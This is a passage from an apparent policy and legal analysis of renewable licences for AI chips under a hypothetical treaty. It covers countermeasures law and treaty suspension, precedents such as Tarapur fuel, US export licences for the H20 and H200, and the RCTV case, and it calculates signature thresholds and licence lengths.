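B's breach doesn't have to concern AI. A could in principle withhold chip licences because B had violated a fishing agreement, although the commission thinks a response in the same field is more likely to be proportionate. In the earlier example, A held back licences during a dispute over car tariffs. If B's tariff was high but legal, B had committed no breach that A could respond to. If the tariff broke WTO rules, A had to use the WTO's procedure, because WTO members have agreed not to settle such disputes by themselves.

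Article 52 then requires A to call on B to comply, notify B of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. Leaving a licence application "under review" meets none of these requirements. Earlier negotiations might count as the call to comply, but A can hardly claim to have notified B of countermeasures if it denies taking any.

A can take urgent countermeasures without first giving notice of its decision and offering negotiations when it needs them to preserve its rights, but it must still demand that B comply. The commission had in mind cases such as freezing a bank account, which would fail if the target had time to withdraw its money. A could make a similar argument if B was hours away from finishing a forbidden training run. Some governments would allow more secrecy. In 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, argued that a state responding to a covert cyber operation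 does not always have to give prior notice. A would have trouble using that argument for chip licences, because B already knows who signs its licences and A would have no covert method to protect.

The refusal must also be proportionate to the injury, taking into account how serious the breach was and which rights are at stake. Two cases that the commission discusses give a sense of the standard:

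- In 1978 an arbitration tribunal considered a dispute in which France had stopped an American airline from switching to a different-sized aircraft in London. The United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. This was harsher in economic terms, but the tribunal accepted it because an important principle of American aviation policy was also involved.
- In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled on a joint dam project that Hungary had abandoned. Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the Danube. The court agreed that Hungary had broken the treaty but found the response disproportionate, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

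If A stopped all of B's chips because B had hidden 3,000, as in the earlier example, A could argue that the hidden chips were training a dangerous model and that the whole agreement depended on preventing this. The aviation case would help A, since the tribunal considered more than the money at stake. The Danube case would help B if the refusal also shut down ordinary services that the treaty entitled B to.

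Under Article 50, countermeasures also may not affect fundamental human rights. The commission cites a UN committee's distinction between pressuring a country's leaders and causing suffering among its most vulnerable people. If hospitals depended on the chips to treat patients, A would need to renew the licences for those chips whatever B's government had done.

One condition is that A should, as far as possible, choose a reversible measure. Licences meet it unusually well because a cutoff is so easy to reverse. B would not recover the lost computing time, but the commission accepts that a state can't always undo every effect. A chip that permanently destroyed itself when its licence expired would be much harder to justify.

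Finally, A must stop once it has achieved a legitimate aim. Countermeasures exist to make B end its breach and repair the harm, and the commission says that they are not a punishment. When B has returned the chips and made good any damage, A must renew, and cannot keep the chips switched off while it bargains over tariffs. A must also resume signing if B has ended the breach and the dispute is before a court that can make a binding decision.

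### Which states may respond

The right to take countermeasures belongs to the injured state, and it isn't always obvious which state that is. If B hides chips in breach of a treaty that limits every party's computing power, every party could claim to be injured, because each accepted the limit on the understanding that the others would too. But if B only breaks a promise to share safety data with state C, A has suffered no injury of its own.

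The commission found no clearly recognised right for A to take countermeasures on behalf of C or of the treaty's members in general, and left the matter open in Article 54. One of the examples that led it to do so was from 1998, when Britain stopped Yugoslav flights during the conflict in Kosovo without giving the 12 months' notice that an aviation treaty required. The British government said that President Milosevic's government had lost the right to insist on notice because of his human rights record, while Yugoslavia called the ban unlawful.

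In the Nicaragua case, the United States accused Nicaragua of intervening in El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. The International Court of Justice held that, even if this was true, only those three countries could have taken proportionate countermeasures. The ruling mainly concerned the use of force, so it does not settle whether A could withhold a chip licence for C's benefit. But it gives B a good argument against A doing so if A is the only issuer and B's dispute is with another country.

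### Suspending the treaty

A could also try to suspend its duty to renew, rather than excuse a breach of it. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* allows a state to suspend a treaty with one other party if that party has committed a material breach. A material breach is a rejection of the treaty without a legal basis or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. Hiding 3,000 chips might qualify, but miscounting 40 in an annual report would not.

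When a treaty has more than two parties, A has less freedom to act alone. The other members can suspend the treaty for B if they all agree. A can also suspend it between itself and B if the breach has specially affected A. If the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach radically changes the position of all the others, any innocent party may suspend its own obligations. Lawyers usually give disarmament as the example, and a limit on AI computing power would be a strong candidate for this rule.

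Under Article 65, a state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the other parties of what it proposes and why, and must normally wait at least three months for objections. If licences last a week, A would have to sign about 13 more sets for B during the wait. A could shorten the wait in a case of special urgency, which might well include a dangerous training run, but it would still have to send the notice.

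Suspension could also hurt A. If A suspended the entire treaty in its relations with B, B would no longer owe A inspections or limits on training while the suspension lasted. B's chips would remain locked because A held the key, so B would have a strong reason to look for a way around the lock, and A would no longer have a right to inspect B's data centres. Suspending only the duty to renew would make more sense for A, but B might reasonably object that A was keeping the parts of the treaty that suited it.

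### Two views of economic pressure

The analysis so far assumes that a state may put economic pressure on another as long as it breaks no specific obligation. Many governments reject this. *Rethinking economic sanctions in a shifting global order* (2025), a journal editorial, describes two irreconcilable views. States that impose sanctions without UN approval defend them as countermeasures, taken on their own behalf or for other states. Another group, led by China, Russia and countries of the Global South, considers such sanctions illegal whatever their aim.

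The permissive view has the simpler legal argument. States are free to choose their trading partners, and *Third-Party Countermeasures*, an article on customary international law, quotes the conclusion that no customary rule prohibits economic sanctions. The Nicaragua judgment also supports this view. Nicaragua argued that the aid cut, the sugar quota and the embargo together amounted to unlawful intervention in its affairs, but the court said it could not regard them as a breach of the customary rule against intervention.

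Opponents rely on the same rule and on the equality of states. A 1970 UN General Assembly declaration says that no state may use economic measures to coerce another into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights. Koechler (2019), in *Sanctions and International Law*, accepts unilateral sanctions only as countermeasures by a directly affected state or under the security exceptions in trade law. *Are European Union “Sanctions” against Russia Compatible with International Law?* (2025), published in a Moscow law journal, also argues that sanctions are unlawful without a link between the state imposing them and the state being punished.

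The permissive view seems to describe current law better, partly because states on both sides impose these measures. China has announced "countermeasures" against the American arms makers Raytheon and Lockheed Martin. But the court explained its 1986 ruling only briefly, and limited that explanation to the measures in the case. After the United States cut its quota, Nicaragua still had its sugar and could look for another buyer. A lapsed licence stops machines that B already owns, on B's own territory, and B can't buy the missing signature elsewhere. B could argue that this is closer to interference in its affairs than an ordinary embargo. A's best reply would be that B agreed to the arrangement when it joined the treaty.

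The disagreement would be a practical problem for a chip treaty that included both the United States and China. If the text didn't say whether the issuer had to renew, American lawyers could cite respectable authorities to show that a refusal was ordinary retorsion, and Chinese lawyers could cite equally respectable ones to show that it was illegal coercion.

### The television channel that lost its licence

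Courts have sometimes found that a refusal to renew was a punishment. Radio Caracas Televisión (RCTV), one of Venezuela's oldest channels, often criticised President Hugo Chávez. Its broadcasting concession ran out in May 2007 and the government declined to renew it. According to Stabroek News' *Rights court tells Venezuela to restore opposition TV* (2015), the government said that RCTV had backed a brief coup in 2002 and that a public service channel needed the frequency.

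In *Case of Granier et al. (Radio Caracas Televisión) v. Venezuela* (2015), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may regulate its airwaves and that RCTV had no right to automatic renewal of its fixed-term concession. But the court found that Venezuela had violated freedom of expression by refusing to renew the concession. The American Convention on Human Rights prohibits indirect restrictions on expression, including the abuse of official control over broadcasting frequencies. Media Defence's *Inter-American court orders RCTV reinstatement* reports that the court concluded the refusal was really meant to "silence critics of the government".

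The court presumed that officials act lawfully unless someone proves otherwise. Its judgment covers, over several pages, what officials said about RCTV before the decision, including statements that connected the concession to the channel's coverage. Chávez announced in December 2006 that there would be no renewal, three months before the ministry formally informed the company. Media Defence, which intervened in the case, described the government's explanations as varied and often inconsistent. The court could also compare RCTV with Venevisión, another private channel whose concession expired on the same day. Venevisión had softened its criticism of the government, and the government renewed its concession.

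The RCTV judgment shows that a state with no duty to renew a permission can still break the law by refusing for a forbidden reason. This is difficult to apply to chip licences, first because the refusal violated a human right of RCTV's journalists and managers, while B has no equivalent right to computing power. Unless the treaty restricts the purposes for which A may refuse, B would have to rely on the general duty to perform treaties in good faith.

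The duty of good faith has some force between states. In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), the International Court of Justice considered a treaty that let France refuse legal assistance if it believed its essential interests were at risk. The court said France had to exercise even this wide discretion in good faith, but didn't find that it had acted in bad faith. Djibouti won on the narrower point that France had given no reasons for refusing, although the treaty required them.

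Proving a hidden purpose would be harder for B than it was for RCTV. Chávez attacked the channel on television, whereas A's trade minister could ask the licensing office privately for a delay. A could then refuse to hand over its records on grounds of national security. International judges may draw inferences when one state controls the evidence, as they did in the Corfu Channel case, but only if the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. B might also lack a close comparator, which RCTV had in Venevisión. If A issues licences to only three states, it can usually point to some difference that might explain why it renewed the other two.

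B would also need a court with the power to hear its case. Venezuela accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction in 1981. It left the convention in 2013, but the court could still hear the case because the events happened before then. The International Court of Justice has jurisdiction only over states that consent. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction over Nicaragua's claims and took no further part in the case after January 1985.

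Even a successful claim may come too late. The Inter-American Court ruled eight years after RCTV went off the air. It ordered Venezuela to return the channel's equipment so that it could broadcast again (Bertoni, *Finally, Something New Under the Sun!*), but Venezuela's supreme court declared the judgment unenforceable within days of its publication. An interim order is faster. Nicaragua applied to the International Court of Justice for one on 9 April 1984 and obtained it on 10 May, 31 days later. If B applied on the day it received its last week-long licences and the order took as long, its chips would stand idle for 24 days. For 100,000 chips at the $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier, the lost rent would be about $115 million.

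## How suppliers have used permissions that must be renewed

Disputes over renewal rarely reach a court. The country that depends on a supplier usually negotiates, waits or looks for another supplier. No state depends on another for chip licences yet, but India once depended on the United States for reactor fuel. South Korean companies still need American consent to equip their factories in China, and Chinese companies need American consent to buy Nvidia's better chips.

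These cases show what a supplier can do with such a power and what reasons it gives. They can't show how often suppliers abuse it, because the press reports disputes but not routine approvals. Calculating that rate would require every application and the real reason for each decision, but governments usually keep licensing records secret.

### Fuel for Tarapur

In 1963 India and the United States agreed on a nuclear power station at Tarapur, near Bombay. American firms helped to build it, and the United States committed itself to supply its fuel until 1993, as ThePrint recounts. The agreement also barred India from using any other supplier's enriched uranium in the station. Each shipment still needed an American export licence, so the supply could fail at any delivery despite the commitment.

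India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The plutonium came from a reactor supplied by Canada, not from Tarapur, but the test turned many members of Congress against nuclear exports to India. In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required a customer to accept international inspections of all its peaceful nuclear activities. India allowed inspections at Tarapur but not at all its other sites. In the same act, Congress said it wanted to confirm that the United States was a reliable supplier to countries with effective non-proliferation policies.

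The new condition did not cover existing customers' applications filed before 10 September 1979 for shipments due before 10 March 1980. India applied for fuel in September 1978 and August 1979, meeting the filing deadline both times. But the US government held back its approval while it pressed India to accept broader inspections, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium* (1980). India refused, and the March deadline passed without a shipment.

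### Four decisions in 1980

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that issued the licences, ruled on 16 May 1980 that the applications no longer qualified for the grace period. The vote was 5–0, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Proliferation* (1980). The NRC cited Joseph Nye, a State Department official who had told Congress in 1978 that customers must accept full inspections within two years. The State Department replied that India had applied in time and that the first shipment under each licence had reasonably been planned to take place before March.

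The American government was largely responsible for the delay. If a chip treaty let new conditions apply to any renewal still pending on a certain date, an issuer could create a ground for refusal by delaying its decision until then.

President Jimmy Carter overrode the NRC on 19 June and authorised the export of 39,718 kilograms of uranium. The law let him do so if withholding the fuel would seriously harm non-proliferation or endanger American security. Carter (1980), in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, gave Congress several reasons:

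- The exports would keep India talking about inspections and nuclear tests.
- India could not claim that the United States had broken the 1963 agreement and so freed it to reprocess the used American fuel, which would yield plutonium.
- Inspections and other American controls on the fuel would continue.
- The United States needed better relations with India after the crisis in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

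A State Department official had called the last reason a major factor, although it had little to do with Tarapur. Here, unrelated politics helped India, which was waiting for the fuel.

Congress could still block the shipment if both chambers voted against it. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter* (1980) reported that even Senator John Glenn, a leading critic of nuclear exports, was "torn two ways". The House rejected the shipment by 298 votes to 98 on 18 September. Opponents of the shipment said approval would encourage the spread of nuclear weapons, while supporters said Congress was merely punishing India for its ties to the Soviet Union. Six days later the Senate let the shipment go ahead by 48 votes to 46, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Carter had telephoned several wavering senators from Air Force One.

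India had not changed its policy on inspections between May and September, yet the NRC refused the fuel, the president granted it, the House voted to stop it and the Senate narrowly allowed it. A country that depends on renewal therefore has to worry about more than the issuer's current leader. But the Tarapur dispute was unusually open. The condition concerned nuclear weapons, Congress had written it into a public law, and Indian diplomats could read the arguments and count the votes.

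### What each side said the other had broken

In the 1963 agreement, the United States had promised India 30 years of fuel and made itself the only permitted supplier, so India argued that Congress could not add a condition 15 years later. If the Americans stopped deliveries, India would consider itself free to reprocess the used fuel.

American critics answered that India had broken its promises first. The reactor that produced the plutonium for the 1974 test had used American heavy water, which India had agreed to use only for peaceful purposes. India said the explosion was peaceful. The US government also maintained that its controls on fuel already delivered would still apply if deliveries ended.

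No court ruled on these claims. India had the stronger argument about the fuel, since a state can't normally use its own later law to excuse breaking a treaty. The American concern about India's weapons programme was also justified, as India's nuclear tests in 1998 showed.

In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would supply Tarapur instead, with inspections continuing. India got its fuel, and the two governments no longer had to settle their Carter-era quarrel over the new American law. But India still depended on the United States for spare parts, and when it urgently requested reactor components for Tarapur, nine U.S. senators objected in *Senate Resolution 198* (1983).

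France stopped supplying fuel when the original agreement ended in 1993, because by then France also required inspections of all a customer's nuclear sites. China and then Russia supplied Tarapur after that. A new agreement between India and the United States entered into force only in December 2008. American companies still could not start trading at once, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2009), because the president first had to certify that India's new inspection agreement was in force.

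### Annual approvals for Korean factories

Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory-chip makers, run large factories in China that use American equipment. SK Hynix agreed to buy one of them, in Dalian, from Intel for $9 billion in 2020. The United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022 but at first exempted foreign-owned factories. In 2023 the Commerce Department gave the two companies broader standing permission, known as validated end-user status, to bring in equipment without applying for a licence each time.

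The department revoked this permission in 2025, calling it a "Biden-era loophole". It replaced it with annual licences that limit how much equipment suppliers may ship, as AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reports. The change took effect at the end of that year, and both companies received approvals for 2026. Under the new system they can maintain their Chinese plants but can't import equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology, according to Nam's *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026).

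In November 2026 SK Hynix was still negotiating its 2027 licence for Dalian. By 5 December, less than four weeks before the new year, there was no public report that either company had received approval for 2027. This does not mean that Washington plans to refuse.

A separate request shows that delaying a licence can have the same effect as refusing it. SK Hynix also wanted to fill empty factory space in Dalian with American equipment. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to use the extra income to help pay for two plants in New York State that would cost about $45 billion. Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times after late August and redrafted the applications with the department's help. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler repeated that he did not want American equipment to expand or upgrade Chinese production, but the department did not formally deny the licence.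 The Treasury, which also had to consent, said it would wait for Commerce.

Solidigm dropped the New York plan on 4 December, Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reported. The licences had still not arrived. One of Reuters' sources said a weak market for flash memory, which the plants would have made, also contributed to the decision.

The Trump administration was pressing SK Hynix to build more in the United States, but Solidigm itself had tied the New York plants to the Dalian licences. The Commerce Department held up those licences even though approving them might have brought a very large investment. Its stated concern was Chinese production, according to Lee (2026) in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*. On the public evidence, the department put that concern ahead of the New York plants, rather than withholding the licences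 to make the company invest in America.

### The H20 restriction and its reversal

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within American export limits. In April 2025 the US government told the company that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. According to Nvidia, officials said they required the licence because Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer.

The government did this by private letter. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, can use an "is informed" letter to restrict one manufacturer's products. Nvidia later reported that it could not ship $2.5 billion worth of H20s. AMD, its main American competitor, had warned of losses of up to $800 million on a similar chip, the MI308.

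On 15 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences. The law firm inferred a connection with trade talks, in which China seemed to have agreed to resume exports of rare-earth minerals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that day that the H20 decision was part of the agreement over rare-earth magnets. He also argued that selling China a less advanced chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology.

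The H20 did not change between April and July, so the government had either decided that the supercomputer risk was smaller than it first thought or accepted the risk in return for magnets. It could reasonably say that the magnets were a security matter too, since fighter jets and missiles need them. But an issuer of chip licences could use the same kind of argument to justify bargaining over almost anything.

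In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from Chinese sales of the two chips in return for the licences, according to Digital Watch's *Nvidia and AMD to pay 15% share of China AI chip revenue*. President Donald Trump said he had first asked for 20%. Critics warned that the deal undermined the security case for export controls and would make it harder to persuade allies to adopt similar controls. Their argument is strong because a payment to the US Treasury does not change what a Chinese laboratory can do with an H20.

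A wider trade truce followed in November 2025. China paused new controls on rare earths, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its own controls to the affiliates of blacklisted companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless the government extended it. Each side had made part of its restraint temporary, so it could offer the same restraint again a year later.

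### Selling the H200 to China

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to China in return for 25% of the revenue. A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 ended the presumption that officials would refuse such licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) instead promised a case-by-case review if the exporter met several conditions:

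- China and Macau could receive no more than half as many units of a chip as the exporter had shipped for use in the United States.
- The sales could not delay orders from American customers.
- The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote users.
- An independent American laboratory had to test each shipment.

These conditions were fairly specific, but meeting them did not oblige the government to approve a sale, so an applicant that met them all still could not know what the answer would be. BIS called the policy "discretionary" and said it was protecting American leadership in AI. It also used a legal exemption to issue the rule without first asking for public comment.

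The government turned to a tariff to collect its share. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the White House imposed a 25% tariff on chips of this class, with exemptions for most American uses, and tied it to the earlier revenue promise. Chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for testing before they can go to China, so the tariff can apply to them.

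Officials had approved 879,868 chips by the end of May 2026. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, a 25% tariff on all of them would raise:

879,868 × $30,000 × 0.25 ≈ $6.6 billion

A licensing office that can bring in this much money has a reason to approve sales it might otherwise refuse. Critics of expiring chip licences worry mostly that the issuer will withhold them unfairly, but an issuer that profits from renewals might also keep licensing a state that had broken the rules.

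### What the licensing records revealed

The approval figures became public only because Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a legal power to release them in November 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the export-control law. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China.

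Four of the buyers are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, as Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported. A South Korean news report by 정 (2026), *中 AI 막는다던 美⋯군사 연계 기업에도 칩 수출 허가*, gives the numbers:

| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
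| Total | 272,000, or 31% of all approvals |

Of the four companies, only Tencent was on the list when officials approved the sales. The Pentagon added the other three in June 2026, after the period the records cover. Being on the list doesn't automatically prevent Commerce from granting a licence. Commerce said it had reviewed each case under the January security requirements, and Nvidia said it had since stopped supplying H200s to China. The records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they don't show whether any of the chips arrived.

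Approvals covered about 26% of the chips requested. The other 74% may include pending, withdrawn or repeated applications as well as refusals, and any refusals were not necessarily political. A rate of abuse therefore can't be calculated from this disclosure, even though it is unusually large.

### Data centres outside China

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips abroad without importing any. In November 2026 Commerce began requiring licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that the main target was companies such as Megaspeed, which had built data centres in Southeast Asia and sold computing time to Chinese technology companies. BIS justified the requirement on security grounds, saying that remote access should not be a way around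 existing restrictions.

Companies in the five countries faced a new requirement because of what some customers in their data centres had done, even though the countries had not broken an agreement with the United States. A chip treaty that let the issuer add conditions would carry the same risk.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although Commerce normally drafts such rules. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as a sign that the White House had forced Commerce to publish it. As at Tarapur, the decision depended partly on which part of the government was in charge.

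The rule also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC told Chinese customers that they would halt some shipments until licences arrived, according to *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026). Some of the chips were for smartphones. An industry source expected the United States to approve many of the smartphone chips, but warned that the wait alone could seriously disrupt production.

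### Evidence of bargaining

Officials gave a security reason for all of these chip controls. The evidence that they also used them for trade or money varies a good deal.

| Decision | Documented link to trade or money | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| H20 restriction, April 2025 | None when the government imposed it | That Washington wanted something to trade away later |
| H20 reversal, July and August 2025 | Lutnick tied it to magnets; the companies agreed to pay 15% of revenue | How much the security assessment had changed |
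| H200 approvals, from December 2025 | A 25% payment, later tied to a tariff | That the money affected decisions on particular buyers |
| Dalian expansion, 2026 | Solidigm made its New York plants conditional on approval | That Washington delayed the licences to get a better offer |
| Overseas data-centre rule, November 2026 | None | That trade talks influenced the choice of countries |

The H20 reversal is the clearest evidence for critics of expiring chip licences. The US government restricted the chip for a stated security reason, then relaxed the restriction three months later as part of a bargain over something else. The Dalian case is evidence against the critics, since officials held to their security position despite a strong economic reason to give it up.

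### Permission to export and permission to run

All these permissions concern exports. If the United States refuses to license a shipment of H200s, the chips already in Chinese data centres keep running. An operating licence would also cover those installed chips, so refusing to renew it would do much more damage, and sooner.

Tarapur comes closer, because a reactor that has already been built still needs fuel. But one delivery can last for many months, and engineers can stretch it by running the reactor at lower power. India waited about 21 months between its first application and Carter's order. If state B had waited that long for week-long licences for 100,000 chips, the lost rent at the earlier assumption of $4.8 million a day would have been:

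640 days × $4.8 million ≈ $3.1 billion

The United States has already come close to regulating the use of installed chips. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued guidance on advanced chips for companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate. Exporters needed licences to supply such companies, but "bona fide" data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had "until further notice from BIS". Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the guidance does not define a bona fide operator. If BIS changed its mind, it would have to issue a notice and pursue operators that ignored it. If the chips needed an operating licence, they would stop when it expired, without either step.

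### The search for other suppliers

A country that fears a refusal has good reason to find a second supplier before it needs one. India turned to France, China and Russia, and its engineers developed a fuel for Tarapur from recycled plutonium. When India negotiated the 2008 agreement with the United States, it obtained American support for a strategic fuel reserve. Similar fears in other countries helped persuade the IAEA to set up an international fuel bank.

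Samsung and SK Hynix have begun testing Chinese chipmaking equipment in case the United States tightens its controls on exports and maintenance, according to the Thai news site Bangkokbiznews (2026). The Chinese equipment is 20% to 30% cheaper than Western models, which may be another reason for the tests. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that the two companies are also spending more on their Chinese plants through 2027, even though their access to Western equipment has become less predictable.

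Chinese buyers can turn to a domestic supplier, Huawei, which was already gaining market share when Nvidia and AMD agreed to the revenue payments. Beijing's suspicion that the H20 might contain a kill switch gave them another reason to consider Huawei. Lutnick wanted to keep China dependent on American chips, but a buyer that has seen its supply stop and restart within three months may pay more for a worse chip if the supply is reliable.

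State B could get operating licences from another supplier only if the treaty allowed several issuers, but it could buy or make chips without the licence check. If these were a third as fast, it would need 300,000 of them to replace 100,000 licensed chips, along with more buildings and electricity. That might take years, and the treaty might forbid it. But every refusal that looked arbitrary would make the expense easier to justify at home.

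Carter raised a version of this problem in 1980, when he argued that the United States could lose control over the uranium already in India if it cut off the fuel supply. An issuer that wants a treaty to last has the same reason to renew dependably. But an issuer that expects B to have its own chips within five years may be more tempted to refuse renewal while B still depends on it.

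## How many must sign, and how long a licence lasts

India needed the consent of one government, the United States, for its reactor fuel, and Chinese buyers needed the same government's consent for Nvidia's H20. A chip treaty could instead share the power to renew licences among several issuers. Each issuer's power would then depend on how many signatures a chip needs before it accepts a licence and how long each licence lasts.

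The number of signatures required and the length of a licence may matter more than the treaty's councils and committees. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that the people affected by an AI agent should decide together whether it may keep running, and that signed chip licences should enforce their decision. It points out that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority. Even if a treaty council voted to renew state B's licences, B's chips would run only if the issuers signed them.

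### The smallest group that can refuse

Suppose a treaty names N issuers, and a chip accepts a licence once k of them have signed it. To stop a renewal, enough issuers must refuse to leave only k − 1 willing to sign. The smallest number that can do this is the blocking group, b:

b = N − (k − 1) = N − k + 1

It follows that k + b = N + 1. With five issuers, k and b add up to six, so each extra signature the treaty requires for a renewal reduces the number of refusals needed to stop it by one.

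| Signatures needed to renew (k) | Refusals needed to block (b) | Who can decide B's renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Any one issuer can renew; only all five together can refuse |
| 2 | 4 | Any two can renew; any four can refuse |
| 3 | 3 | Any three can renew or refuse |
| 4 | 2 | Any four can renew; any two can refuse |
| 5 | 1 | Only all five together can renew; any one can refuse |

Aarne and Petrie suggest the one-signature rule as a protection against abuse, but it would restrain only states that are not issuers and have no ally among the five issuers. If B is an issuer, it can sign its own licences, and the other four can never cut it off. Under this rule, any one of the four Security Council members that voted in September 2025 to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted could have kept Iran's chips running if it had been an issuer.

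The majority and unanimity rules that Petrie and colleagues discuss are meant to ensure "international accountability" by preventing any government from licensing a dangerous project on its own. But unanimity weakens accountability for refusals, because any one of the five can stop B's chips, whatever the other four think.

A majority rule lets the smallest bloc take complete control, which requires enough members both to renew licences and to refuse them without outside help. With k = 3, three members are enough. If A, C and D formed such a bloc, they could renew their own licences every week and refuse B's. B and the fifth issuer, E, would be too few to renew B's licences or to block the bloc's. A bloc would need four members for the same control with k = 2 or k = 4, and all five with k = 1 or k = 5.

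With k = 4, B and E could at least refuse to renew the licences of A, C and D. This would give both sides a reason to settle, much like the mutual veto that some writers advocate as policy. The same threshold would also let two states with a grievance shut down the chips of a third state that had done nothing wrong.

Governments might also want their votes to reflect their size. Aarne and Petrie discuss this for votes on rulesets, where a state with enough votes could block a change alone. They say blocking takes N − k votes, but it takes N − k + 1, as in the formula above. Suppose there are nine votes and a renewal needs six. If two large states have four votes each and a small state has one, either large state can block any renewal, and the small state's vote never affects the result.

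### Mistakes, thefts and lost keys

The number of signatures also affects how often chips stop by accident. Suppose licences last a week, there is no reserve, and each of the five issuers has an independent 2% chance of missing the deadline. If all five must sign, the chance of a lapse is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6% a week, or about five lapses a year

If three signatures are enough, a licence would lapse only when three issuers fail in the same week, about once in 250 years. That figure assumes that issuers fail independently, which is not fully true, since one cyberattack could hit several of them. Still, the difference is large enough to make unanimous renewal impractical with short licences, even among governments that trust one another. No one has tested such a system. Ansari found no prototype of a scheme in which several parties must sign before a training run can start, and rates the idea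 as speculative.

If each issuer has one private key and a chip requires k signatures, a thief who steals k keys can forge licences for every chip, and a saboteur who destroys enough keys to leave fewer than k can stop all renewals. Petrie suggested in 2024 that a chip might require signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators, so that one leaked key would not be enough to forge a licence. With five issuers, this means four signatures, so the loss of two keys would stop every chip.

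A treaty could require more signatures for a first licence than for a renewal. In the scheme of Chandra and colleagues, an AI agent needs a larger margin of support to start than to continue, so that small changes in opinion don't keep switching it on and off. States could borrow this idea by requiring four of five issuers to sign a data centre's first licence and two to sign each renewal. Two issuers could then block a new data centre, but closing an existing one would take four. The drawback is that a state could behave well until it had its first licences and then need only two friendly issuers to renew them.

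### Quick stopping and dependence

A longer licence gives its holder more warning and its issuers less control. If each licence lasts T days and the holder has unused reserve licences worth another R days, its chips can run for between R and R + T days after the issuers stop signing, depending on how much of the current licence is left. The holder needs about 365 ÷ T renewals a year.

| | T = 7, R = 0 | T = 90, R = 30 |
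|---|---|---|
| Chips run on after issuing stops | 0 to 7 days | 30 to 120 days |
| Renewals needed each year | About 52 | About 4 |

The longer licence would seriously weaken enforcement. A data centre performing 10²⁰ operations a second, the rate assumed earlier, could complete this many in 120 days:

120 days × 86,400 seconds × 10²⁰ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁷ operations

This is slightly more than the cap of 10²⁷ operations that Aguirre proposed for any model. Even if inspectors discovered a forbidden training run on its first day and the issuers stopped signing the same day, the state might still finish the run. With week-long licences and no reserve, it could perform at most 6 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 6% of the cap.

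The shorter licence makes the holder much more dependent, because the issuers have 52 chances a year to ask for something in return. An issuer that wants a trade concession can also time its refusal for the day a renewal is due, when B has only its reserve left. But if inspectors unexpectedly find a violation, B may have renewed the day before, and the issuers then have to wait the full R + T days. B can therefore count on only R days of warning, which is none if R = 0 and, if R = 30, almost as long as the 31 days Nicaragua waited for an interim order from the International Court of Justice in 1984.

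Hardware limits how short T can be. In 2024 Petrie suggested that a chip record its used licences in memory bits that can be set only once, but existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of these to spare. If each licence used one bit and a chip had 100 bits for a five-year life, its licences would have to last at least 18 days on average. Designers could include more of these bits in new chips, and in his 2025 paper on off-switches Petrie estimates that 2,000 would be enough for daily licences over five years.

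The reserve also depends on the hardware. Under the 2024 design, an owner can store unused licences as files. The main 2025 design prevents this because each licence must match a fresh random number from the chip. An owner could instead collect several licences in a row and add up their allowances on the chip, but a power cut would erase them all.

An owner may also secretly build up a reserve of unused licensed computing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) warns that if a chip counts clock cycles instead of days, its operator could leave it idle and save the allowance for later. A state planning to break the treaty could do this with thousands of chips for months. The paper suggests requiring usage reports, which other states would have to check.

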